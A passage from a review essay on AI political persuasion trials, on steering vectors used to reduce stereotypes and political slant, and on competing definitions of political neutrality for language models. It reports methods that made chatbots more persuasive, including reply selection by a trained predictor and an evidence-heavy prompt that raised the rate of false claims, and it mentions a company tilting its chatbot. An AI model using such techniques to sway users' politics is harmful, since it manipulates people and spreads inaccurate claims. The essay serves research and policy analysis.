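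Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect. A third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favored cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favored increases, often by hardening their original position. But this evidence is weak. Some people change their answer in either direction whenever a survey repeats a question. The study also lost 178 of its 514 recruits, partly because they did not complete the six required exchanges, and people who disliked their chatbot may have been more likely to quit. Much larger trials have found bigger shifts among people who disagreed at the start, though they also had more room to move.

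### How large the effects are and how long they last

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest of these trials, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The models were instructed to persuade people of a particular position. People rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

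The average shift was 9.4 points, or 15.2 among people who had disagreed at first. The most persuasive model without special training was a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, at 11.8 points. An older version of GPT-4o had an immediate effect of about ten points, and 36 to 42 percent of that, or roughly four points, remained one month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to make the models more persuasive. The training method that worked best used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The largest gain from such methods was 51 percent. Fine-tuning chatbots on about 9,000 of the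 most persuasive conversations produced no significant gain.

Prompts helped too. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, 27 percent more than the 8.3 points for models told only to "Be as persuasive as you can." Model size mattered less, since ten times as much computing power in training added only about 1.6 points. Anyone with a small open-weight model and enough conversations to train it on can therefore build a persuasive chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the best combination of model, prompt and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points.

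*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared commercial models with a real campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The study, run in August 2025 with 12,988 participants in total, asked whether immigrants without legal status should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The models raised the share of people in favor by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the video.

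In the same trial, models argued against a $15 minimum wage and moved 13.6 percent of people to that side. A technical fault replaced the matching video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues estimated the video's effect at 5.9 points by adjusting a result from an earlier trial. The earlier trial, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), found no significant difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and campaign videos.

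In November 2025, another 6,157 people talked to newer models that always argued against their stated view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8).

These larger figures aren't directly comparable with Hackenburg and colleagues' 9.4 points, because Chen and colleagues counted how many people were on each side, while Hackenburg and colleagues averaged ratings. If 20 people out of 100 move from 45 to 55 on the rating scale and nobody else changes, support rises by 20 percentage points, but the average rating rises by only two points.

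The comparison with videos is also uneven. In a typical conversation, the chatbot wrote more than 600 words, several times as many as a speaker can say in a minute. The models may have been more persuasive partly because people spent more time with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) made a fairer comparison by having both sides hold text conversations. Across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, AI was more persuasive than human experts, including elite debaters, who had strong incentives to win.

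Two other studies look at decisions closer to real politics. Chen and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) tested 12 models in connection with three elections. The study compared the models' effects with those of advertisements in earlier experiments, but differences in participants and settings limit the comparison. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) used eight real UK petitions and concluded that conversations with AI also influence what people do.

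### Persuasion and accuracy

The most persuasive models in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials made the most factual claims, and many of those claims were wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had instructions to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. The share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. (A language model with web search did the checking, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.)

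With the settings that made models most persuasive, a conversation contained about 22 claims, of which 30 percent were inaccurate. The averages across all settings were 5.6 claims and 16 percent. The most persuasive settings therefore produced between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one across all settings.

But persuasion and accuracy did not always move in opposite directions, as this selection of Hackenburg and colleagues' results shows:

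| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.8 | Positive |
| Second model picks the replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instruction to use invented information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

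(The first three rows come from open-weight models that Hackenburg and colleagues trained for conversation themselves.)

Larger models were more persuasive and more accurate, and telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The false claims therefore look like a side effect of making so many claims. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model eventually runs out of reliable facts and uses weaker material. If so, a campaign that checked its chatbot's claims might lose little influence. A small model under a steering vector could be less accurate than any of these models, given the false quotations in Tam's examples, but no trial has tested such text on voters.

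It is less certain that facts are what persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and Lin and colleagues also found that facts helped. Chen and colleagues used the same facts-and-evidence prompt and found no overall benefit. The prompt made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 points to 11.0.

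To find out why, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Named sources and numbers had no clear relation to how much people changed their minds. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to sign a petition, had the strongest relation. But a model may suggest a next step once a person is already changing their mind, so this doesn't show that calls to action work. Chen and colleagues also tested only two issues, and the value of evidence may depend on how much people already know about an issue.

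### Does personal data make a model more persuasive?

Giving models information about a person made them only slightly more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials. The researchers put people's initial opinions and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations labeled with details such as age and party, and used the same details to choose replies. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. One likely reason is that even a model without this data can respond to what the person writes during the conversation.

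The best evidence that models persuade people more when the conclusion suits them comes from trials in which that fit varied between people. The chatbots in the defense spending study mostly swayed people who shared the chatbots' values. In Aldahoul and colleagues' trial, the shift was 6.1 percentage points smaller when a model argued against a person's party. That result needs replication because it contradicted the researchers' prediction and their pilot study.

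Hackenburg and colleagues held the conclusion fixed and adapted the argument, so these findings don't contradict theirs. A campaign can also choose whom to approach or which issue to argue. In Chen and colleagues' second trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over 26.2 percent of opponents when it argued for the two proposals and 11.8 percent of supporters when it argued against them. The two groups differ in more than their opinions, so the gap may reflect the audience, the direction of the argument or both. The gap is still far larger than any gain from personal data, which suggests that a campaign would benefit more from knowing whom to approach than from adapting its wording to each person.

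### When the chatbot moves toward the user

A chatbot can also use information about its users to shift its answers toward their opinions. This is the reverse of persuasion, but it may still influence people by making them more confident in what they already think.

Just before the US midterm elections of November 2026, researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) looked for such agreement in the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races (*What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). A browser extension sent political questions through each person's account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two language models then scored each answer's slant from −3 (most pro-Democratic) to 3 (most pro-Republican), without seeing which setting had produced it.

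With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. That is less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale, equivalent to one answer in 12 moving by one point. The raters found that ChatGPT made only two outright recommendations in 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, since their sources and tone did not differ much.

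CITP describes these results as preliminary. The audit may miss some personalization, because a model can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. It also measured only ChatGPT's answers, not whether they changed anyone's mind. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues point out in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) that beliefs may shift gradually over many turns of routine conversation, without open persuasion.

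Most persuasion trials would not detect a chatbot's influence if it moved users further toward their own party's side. Suppose a chatbot with memory moves every Democrat two points to the left and every Republican two points to the right. If the parties are equal in size, the average opinion stays the same, but the gap between the parties grows by four points. Aldahoul and colleagues looked for movement toward the model's side, and their models had no information about people's views in advance. Their finding that unsteered models have no detectable effect therefore doesn't show whether a chatbot with memory polarizes its users.

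Fisher and colleagues write that people shifted even more when the model shared their politics, which would be a sign of this. Their budget results don't support the claim, because the largest changes came from Democrats who talked to the conservative model and Republicans who talked to the liberal one.

### Why the effects may be smaller outside a trial

People in these trials were paid to take part, whereas a campaign outside a trial would first have to attract their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on their results. Even with payment, participants in Aldahoul and colleagues' trial wrote nothing in 391 of the three-minute conversations. However, Hackenburg and colleagues' participants completed an average of seven turns when they needed only two to earn their fee. Many people will therefore continue a political conversation once they have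 started one.

A campaign chatbot's effect on average opinion depends heavily on how many people it reaches. CITP cites surveys in which between 8 and 40 percent of American adults had used AI for information about elections. By a rough calculation, a chatbot that reached 8 percent of adults and moved each of them by 9.4 points would shift average opinion by about 0.75 points, or about 0.3 points a month later if 40 percent of the effect lasted. At 40 percent reach, the shifts would be about 3.8 and 1.5 points. Even 8 percent is a high estimate of reach, because most people who ask a chatbot about an election aren't talking to a model that a campaign controls. When the study appeared in *Science*, AISI wrote that there was little evidence of anyone using such systems for malicious persuasion on a large scale.

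People may also dislike attempts to persuade them with AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and UK to imagine that a campaigner or a campaign's chatbot contacted them about an issue. It reports that people responded more negatively when the outreach used AI, and also when it tried to persuade them.

Opposing campaigns can respond to each other, which might cancel out some of their effect. None of the trials described here had two models argue opposite sides to the same person, so they don't measure how much would cancel out. In the closest result, Aldahoul and colleagues found that a conversation with a model that presented both sides had no detectable effect. For the effects to cancel out, both sides would also need to have equally good models and reach the same people. A company that tilts its own chatbot, as someone at xAI did with Grok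 in May 2025, faces no opponent in the chatbot's conversations with users.

Rivals can also attack the chatbot's credibility. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this on 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favored sources from the other party. The strongest version also showed OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. ChatGPT then tried to change each participant's mind in three rounds of conversation.

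Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28 percent less (margin of error 16 to 40 percent). The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34 percent without the warning and 22 percent with it. People who had read the warning wrote more and argued back more. The warning's effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

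The warning may have worked better than this suggests. Only people who had endorsed a mistaken belief could take part, and some of them would probably have given a milder answer the second time even without a conversation. The trial couldn't measure that shift because everyone in it had a conversation. If the shift accounts for 0.30 points of the drop in both groups, the conversation itself moved people by 0.90 points without a warning and 0.56 with one, so the warning reduced the conversation's effect by 38 percent.

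This result seems to conflict with Fisher and colleagues' finding that people who noticed a model's bias were influenced as much as those who did not. Their comparison was much weaker, because it involved fewer than 200 people and did not randomly assign who noticed the bias. People also gave their opinion of the model after the conversation, when it may have been too late to resist its influence, whereas a warning in advance gives them a reason to argue from the start.

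Warnings also have drawbacks. ChatGPT argued for the economists' consensus in this trial, so the warning left more people with beliefs that economists consider wrong. It also slightly lowered people's trust in AI chatbots in general. A politician could use the same tactic against an accurate chatbot, since the warning can work even if it is false.

The size of a shift doesn't show whether the influence was harmful. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes comparing how people's views change after a conversation with a model to how they change in deliberative polls, where members of the public discuss an issue with balanced information. By that standard, a model that changes people's views a lot could still be helping them if informed discussion would have changed their views in the same direction.

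## Can steering remove bias?

Steering vectors can make a model give fewer stereotyped answers on tests, often with only a small loss in its other abilities. The evidence that they can make a model politically neutral is much weaker, partly because there is no agreed answer to test against.

### Equal treatment and political balance

Equal treatment means that a model doesn't change its answer because someone is a woman or a Muslim. Researchers can test this by changing only that detail in a prompt. *MIRAGE* (2026), a test for anti-Muslim bias, pairs prompts that differ only in one name, identity word or item of dress, so a systematic difference between the answers must come from the identity.

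Other tests have an answer key. In one question from BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA), police stop a car carrying David Li and Timothy Schneider for speeding and running a red light, and the model is asked who was driving. The correct answer is that the driver can't be determined from the text.

Balance between political views has no answer key, and turning a left-wing proposal into a right-wing one changes much more than a name.

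Treating groups differently is sometimes right. A synagogue can reasonably require its rabbi to be Jewish, for example. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) tested whether models recognize legitimate differences between groups. Debiasing made them worse at this in nearly every instance, and sometimes turned correct answers into wrong ones.

### One vector for each kind of stereotype

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) computed separate vectors for eight kinds of bias: age, appearance, disability, gender, nationality, race, religion and socioeconomic status. They computed each vector from 300 pairs of BBQ prompts. The prompts in a pair differed only in the answer letter, and one answer was less stereotyped than the other. When they steered Mistral 7B Instruct, its answer to one question about who was driving changed from David Li to "Can't answer."

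This table shows some of their results. The BBQ and MMLU scores are percentages, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A model scores 100 on StereoSet if it always prefers a relevant sentence to an irrelevant one and favors stereotypes exactly half the time.

| Test | No change | Instruction to be fair | Fine-tuning | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, age | 40.5 | 55.8 | 56.5 | 67.3 |
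| BBQ, gender | 53.0 | 56.3 | 59.5 | 67.0 |
| BBQ, religion | 51.2 | 65.7 | 67.3 | 58.0 |
| StereoSet, gender | 58.2 | 54.8 | 72.6 | 62.5 |
| StereoSet, religion | 87.6 | 81.7 | 93.7 | 83.5 |
| MMLU | 50.7 | 34.4 | 27.3 | 46.8 |

The vectors raised BBQ accuracy by an average of 12.8 points across all eight kinds of bias, compared with 8.9 for the instruction and 6.2 for fine-tuning. They also did the least damage to general knowledge. Fine-tuning left the model barely better than guessing on MMLU's four-option questions.

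Steering worked less well for religion. On BBQ, the religion vector helped less than the instruction or fine-tuning, and it made the StereoSet score worse. The abstract's statement that vectors beat prompting in all cases is therefore wrong.

The gains on BBQ may also overstate how much bias the vectors removed. Half of BBQ's questions lack the information needed to answer them, so the correct response is "unknown". The other half are answerable. A hypothetical model might get 6 percent of the unanswerable questions right and 75 percent of the answerable ones, or about 40 percent overall. If a vector made it choose "unknown" more often, those figures might change to 84 and 50 percent. Overall accuracy would rise to 67 percent, even though the model would miss more of the answerable questions. Siddique and colleagues report only the combined figure, so a general reluctance to answer could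 explain part of the gain.

### Scaling the correction to each text

Steering by a fixed amount shifts the model the same way on every text, even though the model may favor men in one sentence and women in the next. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) make the correction depend on the text. They define gender bias as any difference in a model's predictions that arises from how it represents femininity and masculinity, and note that such a difference may or may not be harmful.

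They asked eight models which gender a sentence described and computed

s = P(female) − P(male)

from the probabilities of words such as "she" and "he." To find the gender direction, they measured activations from the average for neutral sentences and gave more weight to sentences with larger scores. The correction is then

h′ = h + λ(h·u)u

where u is the gender direction and h·u is the text's position along it. When λ is −1, the correction is the same as ablation. A text at 3 and a text at −1 both end up at 0. When λ is −2, they end up at −3 and 1, so each text moves to the opposite side.

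With λ at −1, the typical size of s fell from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, but only from 0.65 to 0.32 in Llama 3.1 8B. However, about half the sentences kept words that state the person's gender. If a sentence is about "a woman," the correct answer is "female." A score near zero on such a sentence is an improvement under the broad definition of bias, even though it means the model can no longer identify the stated gender.

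A test on jobs is more convincing because the right answer should not depend on gender. Cyberey and colleagues asked Qwen-1.8B what people with various first names did for a living. Before steering, the model gave feminine and masculine names very different chances of being software engineers or nurses. Steering narrowed the gap for most of the job titles where it had been largest.

The method needed an adjustment to work on a task where the model filled in missing pronouns. Most of the new sentences fell on the female side of zero, including many in which the model favored "he," so the correction was too weak for those. Strengthening the correction did not solve the problem, but measuring positions from the average of a sample of the new sentences, instead of from zero, did help. This suggests that the neutral point had shifted between tasks.

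### Steering only when a detector finds bias

Many answers need no correction, and steering them anyway can do harm. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a detector, a logistic probe that uses the activation at one layer to estimate the probability that the answer will be unbiased. The software steers only when this probability is below 50 percent, by adding to the activation a vector computed from 110 pairs of biased and unbiased answers.

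The detector raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on BBQ from 71.0 to 90.2 percent, while adding the vector to every question lowered it to 62.2 percent. MMLU accuracy stayed at about 68.3 percent.

Both results are weaker than they look. Li and colleagues trained the detector on four-fifths of a dataset that included all 58,492 BBQ questions, so most of the questions in the BBQ test were also in its training data. The dataset also contained 10,266 examples from MMLU, from which the detector could learn not to flag such questions. Scores also barely changed on two other knowledge tests that were not in the training data, which is better evidence that the method is harmless.

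FairSteer had little effect on which sentences the models rated as more likely. In a test that pairs stereotyped sentences with matched alternatives, the six models gave the stereotyped sentence a higher probability about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a model with no preference. Steering lowered this by only 0.4 to 1.5 points. So a vector can change a model's answer to a question about a stereotype while leaving most of the underlying association in place.

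### Costs to other abilities

Reducing one bias can increase another. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four debiasing methods to ten models and tested each model on race, gender, religion and profession. The StereoSet score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6 percent of cases, while scores for the other biases got significantly worse in 31.5 percent of tests. Targeting race, for example, lowered the score for profession by an average of 3.2 points.

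Ablating a direction at one layer reduced the targeted stereotypes in 35 percent of runs, and ablating it at the last five layers did so in 42.5 percent. Both results are poor, since random changes should reduce the stereotypes about half the time. Ablation may have done poorly because Chand and colleagues computed the direction at the last layer but removed it mostly from earlier ones. An instruction reduced the stereotypes in 45 percent of runs, and editing the model's weights did so in 72.5 percent.

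Researchers may be able to predict some of these side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviors affected the others in three models. Side effects were common and often asymmetric, so steering one behavior could change a second even if steering the second didn't change the first. The unsteered model's activations predicted the direction of a side effect much better than simple baselines did, so a developer could screen a vector before using it.

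Steering against bias can also make a text false. Niranjan, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *On the Limitations of Steering in Language Model Alignment*, gave GPT-2 XL, a small, old model, the start of a report on the trial of a man named Farooq Hassan. The unsteered model described Hassan as a violent threat to the community. Steered toward equality and non-partisanship, it wrote that Hassan was "not a party to the lawsuit," which contradicts the prompt. The strange wording may come from the steering vector, if a contrast between "partisan" and "non-partisan" also made "party" more likely. This is one of only three printed examples, so it can't show how often steering causes such errors.

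### Comparisons with prompts and training

Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *BiasGym*, compared prompts and vectors on national stereotypes, such as the idea that people from a certain country are always late. A language model rated each text from 0 (no stereotype) to 3 (highly stereotyped). Their own method first trains an artificial word to stand for a country with the stereotype, then computes a vector and uses it together with a prompt. These are the average ratings across five models:

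| Method | Targeted stereotypes | Other stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 0.42 |
| Prompt with explanation | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| FairSteer | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New vector and prompt together | 0.51 | 0.03 |

The prompt did better than FairSteer on the targeted stereotypes, but FairSteer did better on the others, where the models had less bias to begin with. Using a vector and a prompt together worked well in both cases and did not lower MMLU scores.

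The best argument for steering vectors comes from a study of hiring. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) had models screen résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender, with instructions not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, the instructions kept bias close to zero. When the researchers added details about the employer, such as its name and a description of its culture, Mistral Small's gap in interview rates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favor of Black candidates. Wherever a bias appeared, it favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. In the biased cases the researchers checked, the models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

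Changing the activations kept the gap below 2.5 points in every open-weight model. It also worked when a résumé revealed race only through a college affiliation, although Karvonen and Marks had computed the directions from a separate set of artificial examples. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by between 0.1 points in Mistral Small and 3.7 points in Gemma 3 12B.

Other evidence suggests that a vector can carry over to new tasks if it is built from good examples. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026), a vector that reduced racial bias on one task also reduced it on another in most settings, and the quality of the matched pairs of examples affected how well the vector worked.

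Comparisons of steering with fine-tuning have had mixed results. Siddique and colleagues found that fine-tuning outperformed steering vectors on StereoSet. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), steering reduced bias toward standard English in all six models more than light fine-tuning did, but the steered models still often continued African American English text in standard English.

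### A test on political bias

In *Steering Towards Fairness*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) applied similar methods to politics. They turned statements from the Political Compass Test into pairs of opposing prompts and used these to steer two seven-billion-parameter models, one from Mistral and one from DeepSeek. One method steered at a single layer, using the direction from a logistic probe. The other combined the directions from five layers, giving more weight to those that separated the two sides better, and added the result at all five.

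They scored each answer mainly by counting words from two lists:

bias = (n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

On the economic axis, n₁ is the number of left-leaning words, such as "inequality" and "regulation," and n₂ is the number of right-leaning ones, such as "growth" and "innovation." On the social axis, the lists contrast words such as "diversity" with words such as "heritage." The improvement is

Δ = |bias before| − |bias after|

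so any change that brings the score closer to zero counts as success.

By this measure, the sentence "growth and innovation have left workers poorer" scores as entirely right-wing. An answer with one word from each list scores zero, whatever it argues. An answer with none of the words also scores zero, because the formula includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. A steered model could therefore oppose every tax and still get a perfect score by avoiding the listed words. The score measures changes in a model's vocabulary, not whether its answers have become neutral.

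In English, the combined vector cut the social score by about half, and the single-layer vector cut the economic score by up to 30 percent. Each had almost no effect on the other axis.

The study also reports results in Urdu on a different scale, apparently from a classifier that judged how strongly each answer agreed with a statement. Mistral's economic score went from 2.5 to 0, and DeepSeek's went from −1 to 0. The scores moved in opposite directions, although the published formula pushes both models toward the same side. Either the researchers chose the direction separately for each model, or steering made the answers vaguer, which would also bring the scores close to zero, as in the later study in 33 languages by Nadeem and colleagues.

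The study compares the two kinds of vector only with each other, so it can't show whether simply asking the model for balance would have worked as well. The researchers checked the steered text for length, repetition and grammar, but these checks would not reveal a loss of knowledge. They also warn that such steering could suppress legitimate minority views.

### Why removing a direction does not make a model neutral

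In the earlier two-number example, right-leaning texts averaged 3 and left-leaning texts averaged 1. Ablation moved a centrist text to 0, which is further left than the average left-leaning text. If the averages had been −1 and −3, ablation would have moved the text further right than the average right-leaning text. Zero has no political meaning of its own, which may be why Tam's ablations gave uneven results.

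The usual remedy is centering, which moves each text to a chosen point c instead of zero, as in Ogasawara and colleagues' formula. With c = 2, every text in the example ends up at the midpoint. Karvonen and Marks used centering for race and gender, setting c halfway between the two groups' averages. They had tried ablation first, but it left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

In hiring, the exact value of c matters mainly because of such side effects. Suppose two résumés are identical except for the names, which put one at 3 and the other at 1 along the direction. Ablation moves both to 0, and centering moves both to 2. Both methods remove the difference between the applicants along that direction, which is the purpose of the correction.

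In politics, c determines which views the model expresses. If c is 1, the model writes like the average left-leaning text, and if c is 3, it writes like the average right-leaning one. Both values steer every prompt the same way, so consistency can't show which value is neutral.

The midpoint depends on whose texts the researcher collects. Suppose half of the left-leaning texts now come from socialists and average −1, while the rest still average 1. The average for the left falls to 0, and the midpoint falls from 2 to 1.5. A text at 1.8 that was slightly left of center is now slightly right of it. Including or excluding the socialists is a decision about which views count, so choosing c is a political choice even when a formula produces the number.

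Centering also doesn't guarantee a balanced text. A model held halfway between two averages may not be equally likely to support or oppose a proposal. A balanced essay on abortion usually has a passage for each side, and Kim and colleagues' probes scored such passages as clearly liberal or conservative. Holding every token at the midpoint might make both passages vague instead of letting the model state each case well.

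### Asking or training for balance

Ordinary chatbot training can produce balanced text without removing the partisan direction inside the model. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compared a model before and after this training. The earlier version wrote in a partisan voice, sometimes left-wing and sometimes right-wing. The trained version called abortion "a complex and sensitive topic" and listed arguments for and against. The partisan structure inside the model remained, which the paper treats as a sign that the training is shallow. But a model needs some representation of both sides to describe them accurately, so removing that structure might not improve the model.

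Prompts can also correct a slant, at least when there is a source text to compare the output with. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used biased instructions to slant models' summaries. Adding a prompt that made the models reason step by step brought the summaries close to the neutral baseline. Unlike a summary, an essay on whether to raise taxes has no source text for readers to check it against.

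The wording of the request also matters. When Debevc and colleagues told models to answer as centrists, the models gave much the same answers as they did by default, which scored as left-libertarian on the Political Compass Test. But in the American study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, telling models to be neutral reduced the slant that readers perceived. One possible reason is that a model told to be centrist has to take a position, which it must work out from its training data, while a model told to be neutral can present several positions without choosing one.

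## What could political neutrality mean for a language model?

A politically neutral model would not favor any political viewpoint over another, but people disagree about what that requires. The model could stay silent on contested questions, present every side, or report the evidence even when it helps one side, and it can be neutral by one of these standards but biased by another.

### Six definitions and one question

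Whether the United States should raise its federal minimum wage to $15 an hour depends partly on facts and partly on values. Research can estimate the effects on pay and employment, but it can't settle whether higher pay for some workers justifies job losses for others. The table shows how a model would answer under six definitions of neutrality if 60 percent of Americans favored the increase.

| Definition | Answer to the question | How to test it |
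|---|---|---|
| Refusing to take sides | "I don't discuss that," or facts about the current minimum wage | Count the political questions that the model declines or avoids |
| Presenting both sides | The case for the increase and the case against it | Check whether the text argues for both sides |
| Matching public opinion | "Yes" in 60 percent of conversations, "no" in 40 percent | Compare the model's answers with a survey |
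| Treating mirrored requests alike | Any answer, as long as the model helps equally well with an essay for the increase and one against it | Send matching requests from both sides and compare the responses |
| Equal approval | The answer that supporters and opponents approve of equally, and as much as possible | Have both groups rate several answers |
| Fidelity to evidence | The best estimates of the effects on pay and jobs, whichever side they help | Check the claims against research |

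A model that matched public opinion would give some users the opposite answer from others. If it followed the evidence instead, it would give everyone the same answer but no recommendation. The rule about mirrored requests hardly limits the answer, because it only covers how the model treats one side compared with the other.

Refusing to answer is clear and avoids slanted text, but it withholds help. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out that refusals could keep members of a minority group from learning about their rights. They also argue that taking no position favors whichever side is already stronger. A model can instead avoid the question by giving related information, but that information may itself suggest an answer. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model replies that the current share is 30 percent,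 the user may take that as approval of the figure.

A stricter way to keep a model out of politics would be to train it never to change anyone's views. Stray (2025) objects in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that such a model would have to hide the facts and arguments most likely to change a user's mind, or even lie about them.

Presenting both sides gives users more arguments to consider. But the answer can still be slanted if it includes strong arguments for one side and weak ones for the other. It can also mislead users by giving a poorly supported claim as much space as a well-supported one.

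Many audits compare models with public opinion, but Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that these studies offer no argument that the public's mix of opinions is neutral. Defining neutrality as matching public opinion also leaves open which country's public to match, and a model's answers would have to change with the polls. Under this definition, a model would express a view held by 5 percent of people in only one conversation in 20.

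Testing whether a model treats mirrored requests alike is straightforward, but a model that flattered everyone would pass, since it would praise a conservative's proposal as warmly as a liberal's. Exactly mirrored requests are also rare. For example, Fisher and colleagues suggest that a model should express similar sentiment about Donald Trump and Barack Obama when a user asks how it feels about them. But the two presidents did different things, so a critic of either could object that expressing similar sentiment ignores their records.

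Following the evidence prevents false balance but doesn't settle disagreements about values. It also doesn't rule out slant, since a writer can still leave out key facts or, as Stray notes, question only one side's sources.

### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher and colleagues conclude that full neutrality is impossible. One reason is that the idea of neutrality already favors certain values, such as tolerance and civility. Another is that every position on the political spectrum, including a moderate one, is a political view. They also argue that nobody could confirm that a model was neutral, because its effects on politics are too uncertain and its developers' intentions are hidden.

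In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI commits never to use system messages "to intentionally compromise objectivity" in its own products, such as ChatGPT. This commitment concerns the company's intentions, which outsiders can't directly check, although they could look for slanted instructions if they could see the system messages.

Neutrality is also technically hard to achieve. People choose the training data and rate the answers that models learn from, so their leanings can get into the model. Because a model draws its words at random, it can also be balanced on average but slanted in a particular conversation.

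These arguments are convincing against the idea of a model that is neutral in every sense at once, but weaker against narrower standards. For example, a model could give equally good help with mirrored requests, and a researcher could test whether it does. Fisher and colleagues partly accept this, acknowledging that some specific forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind them.

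They take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree," so a developer can bring a model closer to neutrality without ever reaching it. They propose eight ways to do this, which they call approximations.

Four of these concern a single answer. The model can refuse, avoid the question, present all reasonable viewpoints, or give a slanted answer with a label that discloses the slant. The third option, reasonable pluralism, comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who deliberately left "reasonable" vague.

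Three more concern a system's behavior across many conversations. Uniform neutrality means that the answer doesn't depend on who is asking:

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

Here M(x | K) is the model's answer to question x when it has information K about the user, and L is different information, such as another home state. Under reflective neutrality, the opposite of uniform neutrality, the model adopts each user's own leaning, much as a therapist repeats a patient's thoughts. Princeton researchers measured a small shift in ChatGPT toward users' own parties, which would count against the model under uniform neutrality and in its favor under reflective neutrality. The third technique, system transparency, has developers disclose a model's leanings, for example on a "political nutrition label" that lists economic and social leanings separately.

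The last approximation applies to the whole market. If models with different leanings compete, users can compare them or choose one they like, as they do with newspapers. Fisher and colleagues define this as enough variance between the models' answers, but variance alone isn't sufficient. Ten models ranging from the center to the far left would differ a great deal and still leave conservatives without one that shares their leaning.

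Fisher and colleagues judged the eight techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control over what they see. None did well on all five. Uniform neutrality came closest and failed only on control, because it rules out personalized answers.

They also checked which techniques models were already using. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3 percent of its answers to questions of political opinion, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without disclosing it in 20.8 percent of its answers. GPT-4o labeled all the answers, including its own, and agreed with human labels only 75 percent of the time in a small check. Stanford HAI's brief *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) reports that, across ten models, the open-source ones were generally more biased.

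### Equal approval from opposed groups

For Stray, the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of people who disagree. Wikipedia's editors similarly try to write articles that all the main parties to a dispute accept as an accurate account of their views, even though the parties still disagree with each other. Stray turns this into a rule called maximum equal approval. People approve of an answer when they say it fairly includes their view, and the best answer to a controversial question is the one with the highest approval rate that is equal on both sides.

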